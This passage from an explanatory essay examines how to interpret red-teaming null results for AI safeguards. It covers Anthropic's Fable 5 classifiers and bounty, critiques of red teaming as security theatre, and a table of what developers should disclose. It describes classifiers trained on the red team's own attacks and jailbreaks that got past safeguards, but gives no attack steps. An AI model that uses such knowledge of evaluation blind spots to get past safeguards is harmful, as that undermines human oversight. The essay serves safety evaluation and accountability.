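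The developer then trains its classifiers on the red team's attempts until all six methods fail. The outsider now needs 250 hours on average, a real improvement. But the red team never succeeds again, so the developer sees a null result even though four other methods still work.

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers partly on attacks from internal automated red teamers, then reported that its automated red teamer completed only 5% of the tasks in a test. Anthropic doesn't say whether the same system supplied the training attacks. If it did, the 5% partly measures how well the classifiers had learned to recognise that system's methods. The stricter classifier's success rate against Amazon's technique has a similar limitation, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop that technique. Someone with a different approach might do much better.

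A developer should train on the attacks it finds, as long as different people run the test it bases its claims on. If the classifiers stop 99% of attacks like those in their training data but only 80% of attacks from a new team, the developer should base its risk estimate on the 80% figure.

It can also measure how long the original team needs to get past the safeguards again after an update. Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox method against an earlier version, and took five days to adapt it to the launch version.

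### The charge of security theatre

Some critics doubt that red-team results of any kind deserve the weight developers and governments give them. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no consensus on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what testers should report. They argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people more than it protects them.

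All six exercises found problematic behaviour, yet none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. This could mean that the tests were for show, or that the problems were fixable or too minor to justify holding back the model. Nobody can tell which without knowing what result would have stopped the release. The paper adds that external teams may be more willing than internal ones to recommend blocking a release, but often lack the power to block it.

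Feffer and colleagues think red teaming has some use, because in every exercise it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object to vague claims about what it can prove. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticises current practice for focusing too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models and neglecting lessons from cybersecurity.

Developers can best answer scepticism about red teaming by stating their methods and limits. Microsoft's red team did this in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which acknowledges the scepticism and responds with the team's threat models, case studies and practical recommendations. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bounty is also fairly open about its limits. It discloses that most of the effort went into attacking a different model, which outsiders would not otherwise know.

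Disclosure lets readers judge how much a result is worth, but not whether the developer has reported it accurately. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the system card, and that similar problems are common across the industry. Independent testing is a partial check. The UK institute's findings were among the most informative in the Fable 5 tests, so it is a loss that Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports.

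### What a developer should disclose

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for planning and reporting a red-team exercise. The table adapts the questions to exercises that find nothing and compares them with what Anthropic published about the Fable 5 bounty.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | What Anthropic said about the bounty |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as success, and what testers found short of it | A narrow jailbreak may matter even if nobody finds a universal one | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
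| Which system they attacked | The released safeguards may be weaker | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards in the public part; Fable 5 in the private part |
| Whether the tasks are possible without safeguards | Otherwise testers may fail because the model lacks the ability | Older models could usually complete them |
| How many people took part, and how experienced they were | An hour of a beginner's time may be worth much less than an expert's | Not stated |
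| Hours per person, and how the developer measured them | Many short attempts can't replace a long one | An estimated total for the public part |
| Pay and conflicts of interest | Testers may stop early or keep quiet | Rewards for jailbreaks, then hourly pay in the private part; no amounts |
| Access, tools and information | Misusers may have more | Other AI models allowed; no direct programming access and no going back after a block |
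| Whether the developer trained on the testers' earlier attempts | The safeguards may be strong only against those testers | Not stated |
| What result would have delayed the release | Readers can tell whether the test could have changed the decision | Not stated |

A developer can publish all of this without revealing a jailbreak. It may have good reason to keep the exact questions and the details of failed attacks secret, but it could show them to an independent evaluator.

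A null result is also easier to interpret if the developer reports how the same red team performs against safeguards with known weaknesses. If the developer plants five weaknesses of varying difficulty and the team finds all five, a null result on the real system is much more convincing. If the team finds only two, it has probably missed some real weaknesses too.
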